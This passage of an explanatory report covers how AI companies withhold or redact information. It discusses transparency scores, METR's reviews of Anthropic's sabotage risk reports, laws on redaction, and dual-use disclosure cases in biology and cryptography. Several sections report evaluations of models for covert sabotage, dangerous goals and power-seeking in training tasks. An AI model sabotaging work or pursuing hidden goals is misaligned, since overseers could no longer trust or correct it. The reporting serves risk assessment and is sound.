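A reader cannot tell from that sentence which reason applied to which item, but the items give some indication. Few people who wanted to misuse GPT-4 could have paid for a training run, so knowing the model's size or hardware would have helped them little, but a rival could have used both. If "safety" meant preventing misuse, it explains little of what OpenAI withheld.

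OpenAI may also have meant the danger Bostrom described, in which closely matched developers cut corners to stay ahead. In that case both reasons justify withholding the same facts, because both depend on rivals learning less. A company that cared only about profit could then have published the same report as one that cared only about avoiding a race.

OpenAI added that it planned to give further details to third parties, who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. It did not name them there or promise to publish their advice. Readers could check the reasoning only if someone with the full information reported back, as METR later did for some of Anthropic's documents.

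### The Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives each of 13 companies a score out of 100 for how much it disclosed about its main model. The researchers, most of them at American universities, sorted their indicators into three groups: the resources used to build a model, the model itself, and what happens once people use it.

The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing resources, and the use and effects of their models. They disclosed more about test results, but often gave too little detail about their methods for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately reported how far its training data overlapped with its test questions,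 though rivals would learn very little from this information.

Part of the fall since 2024 may reflect changes in the index. Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. In 2025, six companies did not provide the standard report they were asked to fill in, so the researchers gathered the information themselves. In 2024, companies had supplied new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each when asked. Companies may therefore leave some information undisclosed because they have never bothered to write it down.

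Other changes are harder to attribute to the method. Meta's score fell by 29 points, or about half, and OpenAI's fell by 14. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but last and second to last in 2025. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed in 2024 that training its model took 6 × 10²³ operations, about twice as many as GPT-3, but it gave no figure in 2025.

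### Open weights with closed data

The companies that release weights fell into two very different groups.

| Companies | Main model | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, AI21 Labs | Open-weight | 81 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI | Closed | About 40 |
| DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | Open-weight | 30 |

Wan and colleagues give averages for the two open-weight groups and an average of 36 for all seven companies in the second and third rows, from which the figure for the closed companies is calculated. A company can release its weights without explaining how it made them, and three of the most influential open-weight developers were less transparent overall than four large companies that keep their weights private.

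The scores measure disclosure about data and computing more than disclosure about training methods. Of the 34 indicators on the resources behind a model, 20 concern data and nine concern computing, which leaves five for everything else. Disclosures like DeepSeek's formulas for R1 or Meta's logbook for OPT-175B can therefore earn few points, and a company can publish a detailed technical paper and still score low. The low scores of DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba are good evidence that they said little about where their data came from.

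Mozilla found that all 16 of its open releases lacked data recipes, which fits this pattern. People still use such models heavily. On OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models, eight of the ten models that handled the most text in August 2026 had public weights.

The type of customer may matter more than the type of release. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which may want to know what they are buying. The five scored members of the Frontier Model Forum ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid a conspicuously low score but gain nothing from a high one.

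### What Anthropic blacked out

The index counts what companies disclose but doesn't measure whether they had good reasons for withholding the rest. Anthropic has let an outsider judge its reasons for withholding material from some of its risk reports, which assess whether its models could contribute to a catastrophe.

Anthropic (2025) gave two reasons for removing text from its pilot report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Some passages would have directly increased the risk of misuse, and others were commercially sensitive "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". Anthropic repeated these reasons in its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 and its report on Mythos Preview.

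METR read the pilot report with and without the redactions. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it applied four tests:

- what kind of material Anthropic had removed, and how much
- whether the stated reasons were sound
- whether the removals struck a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's
- whether any removed passage mattered to METR's own disagreements with the report

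Anthropic had removed fairly small amounts of text about how it filters data and trains models, how one generation differs from the next, and how far its internal research had progressed. METR agreed that the removed text fit Anthropic's stated reasons for redaction and that publishing it would plausibly have helped competitors. In each case, METR thought publication would have had only a marginal benefit for transparency or safety, or even a negative effect. It also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every removal in the public text.

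Two removals mattered to METR's assessment. One was an estimate of how much more effective compute Anthropic had used for Opus 4 than for the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7. The other described how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. Anthropic argued in part that if a new model was not dramatically more capable than the old one, experience with the old one was a fair guide to the new one's risks. Readers need to know how much changed between the models to judge that argument. But a rival could use the compute figure to estimate how efficient Anthropic's methods had become.

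METR still thought Anthropic was right to withhold the figures. It asked the company to summarise them, and the final report at least stated that METR had received the estimate and some details about Opus 4.1. Based on what it had seen, METR agreed that the report's conclusion also applied to Opus 4.1. The public can't check that judgment, but it knows that METR made it and what it covers.

Anthropic made five redactions in the next report, on Opus 4.6, and gave a reason for each in a footnote. It cited intellectual property for four and public safety for one. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found these labels mostly right. One of the four passages labelled as intellectual property contained none, although it was commercially sensitive, and METR would have labelled the public safety redaction "public safety and operational security". METR thought that publishing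 any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without much improving the public's understanding of the risk, but that some of the information in one passage could have been published with little downside.

Labeling each removal lets readers estimate how much of the secrecy is commercial, which they could not do with the GPT-4 report. In this case, four out of five removed passages were labeled commercial. But the labels are only as accurate as the company's wording, and it took someone with the full text to find the two that needed correcting.

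Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report*, which covers several kinds of risk, gives readers less information. Its table of contents lists one appendix only as redacted, between an appendix on protection levels and one on the security of model weights. That placement is weak evidence that the redacted appendix concerns security.

### Evidence that never reached the page

A redaction can hide only what the company wrote in the report. METR found that the redacted passages in the Opus 4.6 report had little influence on its own conclusions. It also asked more than two dozen private questions, and the answers changed its view on several points.

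For example, Anthropic argued publicly that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to have dangerous goals because its training and abilities were so similar to those of Opus 4.5. METR learned privately how the scale and training had changed, and ran its own tests. It thought the differences might be too large for Opus 4.5's behaviour to offer much assurance about Opus 4.6. METR considered this a minor issue, but someone who had read only the public report could not have raised it.

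Other answers were reassuring. METR had worried that reinforcement learning tasks might reward a model for seeking power. After Anthropic told it more about an automated scan of those tasks, METR downgraded its concern from significant to minor. It also learned that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, and that staff had done a basic check of those by hand. Anthropic also admitted that a test of covert sabotage had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected faults.

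None of these facts looks very useful to a rival. Anthropic could probably have published the 4% figure and the flaw in the sabotage test and suffered only some embarrassment. This suggests that much of the information outsiders lack was left out because nobody thought to include it or had time to, and that a reviewer who asks questions can be more useful than one who only reads the redacted text.

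METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes a more serious problem. The reviewed section had no marked redactions for METR to comment on, but it relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had not published, mainly a survey of 16 employees on whether Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold.

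Five of the 16 first gave answers that pointed the other way. Anthropic disclosed this in its system card, explaining that it had followed up with the five and that they had misunderstood the threshold or changed their minds. METR found through correspondence that one of them had never directly answered the question, so the published sentence was inaccurate. Anthropic planned to correct it.

The survey was also weak because its most sceptical answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so 16 such answers would still be compatible with a substantial risk. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but largely because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible report of the model automating a field of research. It judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to support the conclusion.

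### How independent the reviewers are

METR reviewed that section under a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic could redact sensitive details from the review and, because the process was still a pilot, could also veto its publication. It did neither. METR was free to say throughout that a review was under way, so a veto would have been noticeable. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not vetoes.

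OpenAI has also had material removed from one of METR's evaluation reports. According to Lucas Sato of METR, the removed material included details of a checklist of assurances, longer extracts from reasoning traces, and some background on an interim report. He wrote that the cuts did not affect the report's conclusions or tone. He thought this kind of company review was reasonable for a public report not intended as formal oversight, which implies that reports intended as formal oversight should meet a stricter standard.

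METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a statement that, except where the text notes otherwise, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. Such a statement does the companies no harm, and it tells readers what they most need to know about the redactions, which is whether they hide anything important to the conclusions.

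All of this evidence comes from companies that chose to cooperate. It shows that redactions can be modest and defensible when a company expects an outsider to read the full text, but it is weak evidence about companies that let nobody check their redactions.

### An incident removed in full

One redaction in Anthropic's August 2026 report is harder to defend. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company gave its model Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft report misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. Claude's review called the section it examined candid and largely faithful, but criticised Anthropic for redacting one incident in full. It rated the incident among the most informative about how well the company's models are aligned, and argued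 that Anthropic could have published a less detailed version.

Anthropic published this criticism and called it fair. A review by the company's own product is a poor substitute for an outside one, a limitation stated in Claude's review, which took 24 minutes. Still, readers learned from it that an important incident was missing, which a black bar alone would not have revealed.

The company did publish other things that made it look bad. In the same report, it disclosed that for eleven months its filters against biological weapons had not run on about 133 million exchanges with contractors, and it raised its earlier estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) said these disclosures somewhat improved his opinion of Anthropic, assuming it was not silently omitting the worst. He also found several of its claims about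 alignment hard to evaluate from outside.

He noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could request an outside review of the report but had not. METR published reviews of two sections in October and November, two to three months after the report came out. When a company releases models every few months, a review this late may arrive after a newer model is already in use.

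### What the law lets companies remove

Anthropic's two reasons for redacting resemble those in state law. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and a report on each new frontier model. Developers may redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. New York's RAISE Act also allows redactions to protect trade secrets and public safety.

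Under the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice, companies give the full safety report on a model to the EU's AI Office. They publish only a summary, and only where the public needs one to assess or reduce serious risks. They can leave out of the summary anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

Under the California rule, developers publish more of the text and keep the rest in case of an investigation. Under the European rule, they publish less but give a regulator the whole report from the start. Neither rule requires anyone to compare the redacted and full versions and tell the public whether the difference matters, as METR did for Anthropic. A regulator with the full text could do this if it had the staff and the legal freedom to comment.

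SB 53 would also have made the GPT-4 sentence harder to write, because it treats cybersecurity and public safety as separate grounds for redaction and lists trade secrets rather than competition in general. METR wanted much the same separation for the fifth redaction in the Opus 4.6 report. But SB 53 applies to safety documents and does not require a developer to publish its architecture or training method, so a company can still leave those out without redacting anything.

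### Summaries of training data

California's Training Data Transparency Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data, covering twelve categories. These include the types of data, whether the data contains private or copyrighted material, how the developer acquired and filtered it, and whether any of it is synthetic. The EU's AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" of training data.

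*What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) describes early compliance as vague. OpenAI's California disclosure lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from human labellers and users. That list would fit almost any large language model. A copyright holder cannot learn from it whether OpenAI used a particular book, and nobody can use it to compare how two models might affect a given group of people.

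Omissions are harder to spot in a summary than in a redacted report. A black bar shows readers that something is missing and roughly how long it is, but a broad category such as "public internet sources" leaves no visible gap. A developer publishing a summary also doesn't have to explain why it left something out. One strong motive for withholding details about training data is unrelated to competition or safety. Orr points out that copyright lawsuits give companies a reason to say as little as possible.

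xAI objects even to the summary and sued over the California law, arguing that the law forces it to reveal trade secrets and unconstitutionally compels speech. A federal court in California ruled against xAI in March, and the company has appealed.

Orr's main objection would apply even to precise summaries. A list of contents shows what a dataset includes but not why the developer included it, and people need those reasons to contest a decision. For example, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run their own web crawlers, but outsiders don't know how these find new pages or which pages they collect first. Research on crawlers suggests that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites. Orr adds that dataset documents are written afterwards and usually present a messy series of decisions as a tidy plan.

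Publishing the reasons could help rivals, a problem that Orr's argument does not settle. The choice of sources and the order of collection are part of the data recipe, and a rival could learn more from an explanation of why one mixture worked than from a list of its sources. Reasons are easier to publish for filters against dangerous material. California's law already covers filtering, though a developer could give a high-level answer in a single sentence.

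### Research that stays inside

Companies also withhold whole papers, which the public can't count as it can count redactions in a published report. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay by a participant in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, collects the available evidence. According to its summary of a Financial Times article from April 2025, Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers had to convince several colleagues before they could publish. Former employees told the newspaper that the company had become especially cautious about papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than rivals such as GPT-4.

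Open models have recently taken less than six months to catch up with closed ones, so a method embargoed for six months could become public after rivals had already matched the model it helped build. This makes the embargo commercially effective. If it also covered a technique for making models safer, other companies would release at least one generation of models without that technique.

The essay calls the deliberate withholding of safety findings for commercial gain "safety hoarding" and suggests several motives. A company might want to be known as the only safe developer, or to be ready before its rivals when regulation tightens. It might have found a safety technique that works but costs too much to use, and not want to be asked why it doesn't use it. It might also hesitate to publicise a problem it can't solve. The essay cites a 2025 study by Sandhaus and colleagues in which people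 in the self-driving car industry said they regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage and were reluctant to share crash data.

According to the essay, more ordinary reasons probably account for most unpublished safety work. Writing a good paper takes time that a busy team may prefer to spend on the next model, and much safety engineering seems too routine to publish. Some findings should stay private, such as a working method for bypassing the safeguards of a model already in public use. Text about misbehaving AI may also end up in training data, where a future model could learn from it.

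Current and former OpenAI employees disagree about how much of the company's safety work goes unpublished. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of it does and that the company should release more. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that OpenAI publishes most of its research relevant to existential risk, but acknowledged that he may be less sensitive to pressure than his colleagues. Steven Adler, who has left the company, said he had met resistance on a few projects that drew attention to such risks.

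French-Owen and Gao may both be right, because they were describing different work. French-Owen mainly meant practical protections against things like hate speech, manipulation and help with biological weapons. Far more people work on these than on existential risk. Details of the protections can help someone evade them, so OpenAI has a better reason to keep them private. Adler's experience is harder to explain that way, because a paper describing a long-term risk gives an attacker very little help.

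In 2023, a senior Anthropic researcher told the essay's author that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, although it did not publish everything. Another said more recently that researchers were generally very free to publish but weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it. All three companies have published important safety work, including OpenAI's warning about training against a model's reasoning.

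One newspaper report and a handful of remarks, several of them anonymous, are thin evidence for a general claim about hoarding, and nobody outside a company can count the papers it did not publish. In March 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed a Frontier Model Forum agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new capabilities. The agreement's public description does not mention techniques for making models safer, which a hoarding company would be most tempted to keep to itself.

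The essay proposes that auditors bound by confidentiality read a company's unpublished safety research and certify whether it shares what it should. METR's reviews show that companies will accept something close to this for a single report. Auditing unpublished research would be harder, because a redacted report at least shows where to look, while a shelved paper may be known only to the team that wrote it. As an easier remedy for work that stays inside only because nobody has time to write it up, the essay also suggests short, less polished research notes, which some company teams already post on their blogs.

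## Cases from biology and cryptography

Biologists and cryptographers argued over publishing dangerous research long before AI companies began redacting their papers. In both fields, researchers have tried to publish a finding while withholding the details needed to use it.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams funded by the US government altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between mammals. H5N1 seldom infects people, but about half of those known to have caught it have died. The teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, wanted to know whether the virus could acquire this ability in nature and what warning signs to look for. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

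The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to read both papers before publication. In December 2011 the board advised the journals to print the general conclusions but remove the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. It had never given such advice before. The advice was not binding, and the journals' editors wanted the government to find a way to give the full text to scientists who needed it.

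No system existed for sharing the details only with approved scientists, and nobody managed to build one in time. Officials would have had to decide which scientists in which countries qualified, then stop them from passing the details on. In February 2012, most flu specialists at a World Health Organization meeting favored publishing both papers in full after a delay. Fouchier had also described his results at a conference in September 2011, so other specialists already knew the experiment had worked.

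The board reversed its advice in late March, after reading revised versions. It now thought the papers would not immediately enable misuse, and that the results could help countries watch for dangerous strains. It voted unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's. The Dutch government made Fouchier get an export licence before he sent his final version to *Science*. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

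Meanwhile, flu researchers had voluntarily paused this kind of experiment, at first for 60 days and eventually for about a year. The US government also began checking research it funded on certain dangerous pathogens for possible misuse, without waiting for a finished paper. Early review leaves more options, because by the time an editor receives a paper, the researchers, their colleagues and the referees all know the method.

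Biologists still disagree about whether to publish papers that could help someone cause harm. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together AI companies, universities and campaign groups, cites a 2018 journal paper on making horsepox. Microbiologists had warned that the information could help someone bring back smallpox.

### Toxic molecules and redesigned proteins

In 2022, Fabio Urbina of Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, and his colleagues faced a similar choice with an AI model the company used to design drugs. Before a conference on new technology and weapons control, the team tested whether the model could also propose toxic molecules. In under six hours it proposed 40,000 that met the team's threshold, including some known chemical weapons, but the team made none of them.

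In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, Urbina and colleagues published the result but withheld the molecules and the specifics of the experiment. A predicted score is far from a weapon, because the prediction could be wrong and someone would still have to make the substance. But withholding these details protected the list of molecules better than the idea. Much of the software and data needed for such work was already public, and any chemist with the right skills now knew that the experiment was worth trying.

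Nobody could issue a fix. The team suggested structured access for such models, but that does not restrict the ones people have already downloaded.

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check each order for dangerous sequences. Bruce Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft and other organisations found that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins in ways that the software often missed. Before publishing, they told the software's makers and worked with them on updates. The updated software caught about 97% of the designs the team thought most likely to work.

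Wittmann and colleagues published their findings in *Science* in October 2025 but put the sensitive data and code under tiered access, which sorts material by how hazardous it is. Researchers who want this material apply to IBBIS, a biosecurity non-profit. The system was ready when the paper came out, whereas in 2011 the journals handling the bird flu papers had to look for a similar one after the papers were written and the dispute was public.

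The two AI cases differ mainly in whether anyone could act on a private warning. Wittmann and colleagues had a short list of companies to contact, and those companies could update their software before an attacker read the paper. The team still had a reason to keep the data restricted, because 3% of the designs evaded the updated software.

### Two attacks that Anthropic published

Encryption and digital signatures rely on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. A large quantum computer could solve some of the problems behind today's systems, so NIST has been choosing post-quantum standards to replace them.

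HAWK, a digital signature scheme, was a candidate for one of these standards and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on it in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*. The company's Claude Mythos Preview model found the attack while working with one researcher. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage.

The attack effectively halved HAWK's key strength. Cryptographers count strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the attacker's work. Halving a strength of 128 bits therefore cuts the work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴, a factor of about 18 billion billion. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day. Publishing the attack let other cryptographers check it, and put no users at risk because nobody had deployed HAWK.

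On 30 November Anthropic published four more papers, on two standards that NIST had already approved, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Both rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In *Feds*, Matishak and Martin (2026) report that Anthropic had first shown its results to the US government and a group of outside cryptographers.

The new attack needs a quantum computer far beyond any that exists. The outside group found that the attack would take far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical, according to *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026). Anthropic still said it was "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run, as quoted in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026).

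The announcement drew a backlash from security experts, who pointed out that useful quantum computers were years away. They could make that objection because they had the papers. If they had only been told that Claude had found a weakness in two government standards, they would have had to guess how serious it was.

### The weaknesses announced in December

Two days later, on 2 December, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director gave the public almost exactly that kind of warning. They said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The agencies judged that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography", but they still wanted industry and government to upgrade quickly.

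The NSA separately told operators of classified and military networks to move faster to post-quantum encryption. It did not name the companies or algorithms at risk. In its guidance, it told operators to find and remove several methods that the government does not approve, including some widely used by websites and cryptocurrencies. Matishak and Martin point out that the NSA did not say in the guidance that anyone had broken or weakened those methods.

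On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies had reported them to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and were "not publishing our methods or exact discovery timelines".

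Some confirmation comes from outside the two companies. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, called the discovery new and valid. Its chief technical officer agreed there was no immediate threat, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, relays a Financial Times report in which two people familiar with the findings said these did not compromise RSA-2048, which protects websites, online banking and email.

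Faisal also reports that bitcoin fell below $52,000 that week as the warnings spread. The warnings may explain only part of the fall, but investors had seen official guidance against methods that cryptocurrencies use and could not find out whether the secret weaknesses were in those methods.

| Anthropic or joint disclosure | What the public got | Was the system in use? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
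| HAWK, July | The attack | No | Designers withdrew it the next day |
| Lattice standards, November | Four papers, after private review | Yes, but the attack is impractical | Standards unchanged |
| Unnamed cryptography, December | Confirmation that weaknesses exist | Yes | Governments and companies hurried to replace it |

Of the three findings, only the December one might let an attacker target working systems before their owners could replace them. Replacement will take a long time. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems by the middle of 2027, several years sooner than they had intended. An executive order from June gives even the most important federal systems until 2030 or later. Some equipment has its cryptography built in, so its owners will have to buy new hardware.

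Withholding the method also hindered defenders less than it would have with HAWK. HAWK's designers had to see the attack to judge whether they could save the scheme, but an organisation that uses one of the weak systems needs to know only that it should move to the existing post-quantum standards. Within about a day, eight large technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the government's call to move, and most of them had no part in the discovery.

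Cryptographers outside the two companies lose more. They can't check whether the weaknesses extend to systems the companies haven't considered, or confirm that the new standards are unaffected. Users have to rely on the companies and the agencies they briefed for that assurance.

Cryptography offers ways to support a claim while keeping the method secret. Someone who says they can break a certain kind of lock can demonstrate it by opening one that a sceptic supplies. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a sceptic that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. In principle, a lab could use one to show that it has an attack requiring given computing resources, even if no existing computer could carry it out. The joint statement included no such evidence. Even a perfect proof would reveal to rivals and hostile governments that the attack exists, but the statement had already revealed that.

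### Whether to pause the research

The US government may have tried to limit the research itself. Faisal cites a New York Times report that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their work on cryptography, and that it wanted any further research confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency. By 4 December, neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed or denied the report.

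*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) gives a similar account, based on VandeHei's own reporting. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government they were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, and it isn't clear whether all of them did. Neither account names its sources.

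OpenAI had apparently already imposed its own limits. Faisal cites a report in The Information that Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, told staff in mid-November to stop using its AI systems on problems whose solutions could break cryptography.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who shared the 2012 Turing Award for work on the foundations of the field and co-invented zero-knowledge proofs, argued against slowing the research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts that researchers should be careful about disclosing discoveries that threaten systems in use, and that defenders may need time to prepare. But she opposes slowing discovery itself, on the grounds that modern cryptography is strong largely because people have spent decades attacking it in the open, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will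 stay inside one country or a few companies.

Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject. Anthropic and OpenAI, which quoted her argument in their joint statement, have an interest in being free to continue. Her argument about independent discovery is still a good one, because two companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other. This suggests that a third could too, and a pause in America would not stop it.

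According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the American work and build on it. A foreign team might need years, or a great deal of computing power, to find what it could copy from a badly protected server in an afternoon. Goldwasser's point about independent discovery doesn't address this risk, because research can be stolen only after someone has done it.

The size of each danger depends on how far behind the other country is. If it would make the same discovery in three months, a pause mostly deprives defenders of three months' warning, but if it would need three years, the unfinished research may be the most dangerous thing the lab owns. Outsiders can't estimate the gap, partly because the companies withheld their timelines.

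The small team that the NSA reportedly asked for is a compromise between the two positions. Defenders would still learn about weaknesses, and fewer people would know the details. This arrangement would also leave one agency with a lot of influence over what the public hears. The NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it could have reasons to keep a weakness quiet other than giving defenders time.

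### What the Partnership on AI took from older fields

The Partnership on AI tried to turn this kind of experience into publication norms for AI research. It asked people across the field for their views and produced a white paper with six recommendations for individual researchers, leaders of research organisations, and conferences and journals. The Partnership thinks that publishing as openly as possible is the responsible choice in most cases.

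For the exceptions, its guidance lets researchers decide separately whether to share the insight, data, model, code and access through an interface. For example, code that trains a model on one chip has much less potential for misuse than code that anyone can easily scale up to hundreds of chips.

The guidance then offers several ways to time a release:

- delay it until protective measures are in place
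- release weaker versions first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2
- wait for a particular event, such as another group coming close to publishing the same thing
- announce a fixed date in advance
- set a date for reconsidering the decision

Wittmann and colleagues used the first of these. Anthropic and OpenAI have not announced a date or an event after which they would publish the December methods.

The Partnership borrowed the idea of coordinated disclosure from computer security, where the person who finds a flaw tells whoever maintains the software before telling the public. It saw that this often won't work in AI because there is nobody to tell. Convincing fake video, for example, exploits human perception rather than a flaw in some company's software, so a researcher who can make it has no obvious organisation to notify. The researcher could tell people who work on detecting fakes, but anyone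 can claim to do that, and checking them takes time and invites complaints about gatekeeping.

One idea from biology is to sort work by risk. American laboratories follow numbered biosafety levels, each with its own precautions, and AI research could have levels with different publication rules. Another idea, from government secrecy, is to publish a redacted version. Nuclear research is a warning as well as a model. In the United States, some nuclear information is "born secret", meaning classified from the moment it exists, but after the Fukushima accident in 2011 some people argued that the nuclear field needed more openness.

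The Partnership also listed ways its own approach could go wrong. A careful lab might delay a release to work on safeguards, and a competitor might then launch a similar system without them. A lab might publish the parts it thinks are safe and find that a student can rebuild the rest. A company might adopt a strict policy to protect its intellectual property and describe it as responsibility. Readers of the GPT-4 report could not rule out that last possibility.

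Scientists also want credit for being first, which pushes them to publish early. The Partnership suggests that a researcher could publish a cryptographic hash of a paper, a short code calculated from its text that reveals nothing about the contents. When the researcher releases the paper later, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the text existed on the earlier date. Anthropic and OpenAI could have given sealed evidence of their discoveries to a third party and then published a hash of it, which would have let future readers confirm the date without the companies revealing the discoveries now.

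Wasil and colleagues reviewed the same older fields and proposed something similar, private repositories that record when a lab stored each finding. They also want labs to set up review boards, drawn from their safety and security teams, to assess catastrophic risks before the lab publishes a paper or shares a model. They argue that sharing less can lower the risks of accidents and misuse and ease the race between labs. They also point out that a lab can publish a withheld finding later but can't withdraw a published one. That is a good reason to wait when waiting does little harm. But if a lab delays reporting a weakness in encryption that people are using, those people may be exposed in the meantime, and publishing later won't undo the harm.

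### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Coordinated disclosure depends on someone being able to fix the flaw. The finder keeps the details private for a while so that it can be fixed, after which they are nearly harmless. This works for a flaw in a hosted model but not for one in an open-weight model, because a fix cannot reach copies that people have already downloaded. If the danger is something the model can do, as with Urbina's molecules, there may be no flaw to fix.

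Fixes in cryptography are also incomplete, because new encryption protects only messages sent after the change. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. The owner of a recorded message can't take it back, just as a developer can't take back a downloaded model. But the message may become less important with age, while the model keeps its abilities for as long as someone has the hardware to run it.

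Once nearly everyone has replaced the weak cryptography, Anthropic and OpenAI could publish their methods with little risk, and other researchers could learn from them. Delaying the release of model weights likewise helps only if defences improve in the meantime; otherwise it just postpones the risk. Updating DNA screening software before the release of a capable protein-design model would be a good use of such a delay.

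A training method has more in common with Anthropic's lattice attack. Anyone can read the attack, but nobody can carry it out because it needs a quantum computer that doesn't exist. Similarly, few organisations can afford the training run that a frontier recipe needs. Experts can therefore study both long before most people could use them. This protection weakens as hardware improves, and it is already weaker for the recipe because several rivals have enough computing power today.

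Misusing the bird flu methods would have required a specialised laboratory and considerable skill, but nothing on the scale of a frontier training run. Rules written for papers like those would therefore be too strict for most large-scale training methods if the only concern were misuse by individuals or small groups. They would better suit cheap techniques, such as a way of fine-tuning a public model to be more dangerous.

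Weights are more like the altered virus than the paper about it. The argument in 2011 and 2012 was over the text, and nobody proposed sending samples of the virus to anyone who asked. Weights are also much easier to copy than a virus, and a user doesn't need a biologist's training to run them.

Bird flu researchers could withhold a method without worrying that their tools would rediscover it for someone else, but an AI model that has found a weakness in encryption can probably find it again for another user. Anthropic and OpenAI seem to recognise this problem, since they have tightened security around their most capable models and are adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

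Those safeguards don't apply to other companies' models. Open-weight models have recently matched the general test scores of public closed models within about two to six months. Open models could take longer to match the models that found the December weaknesses, because those are still unreleased and skill at breaking codes may not rise with general test scores. But the most important federal systems have until at least 2030 to change their encryption. If a model with the same ability becomes free to download before then, Anthropic and OpenAI's decision to withhold details will provide very little protection.
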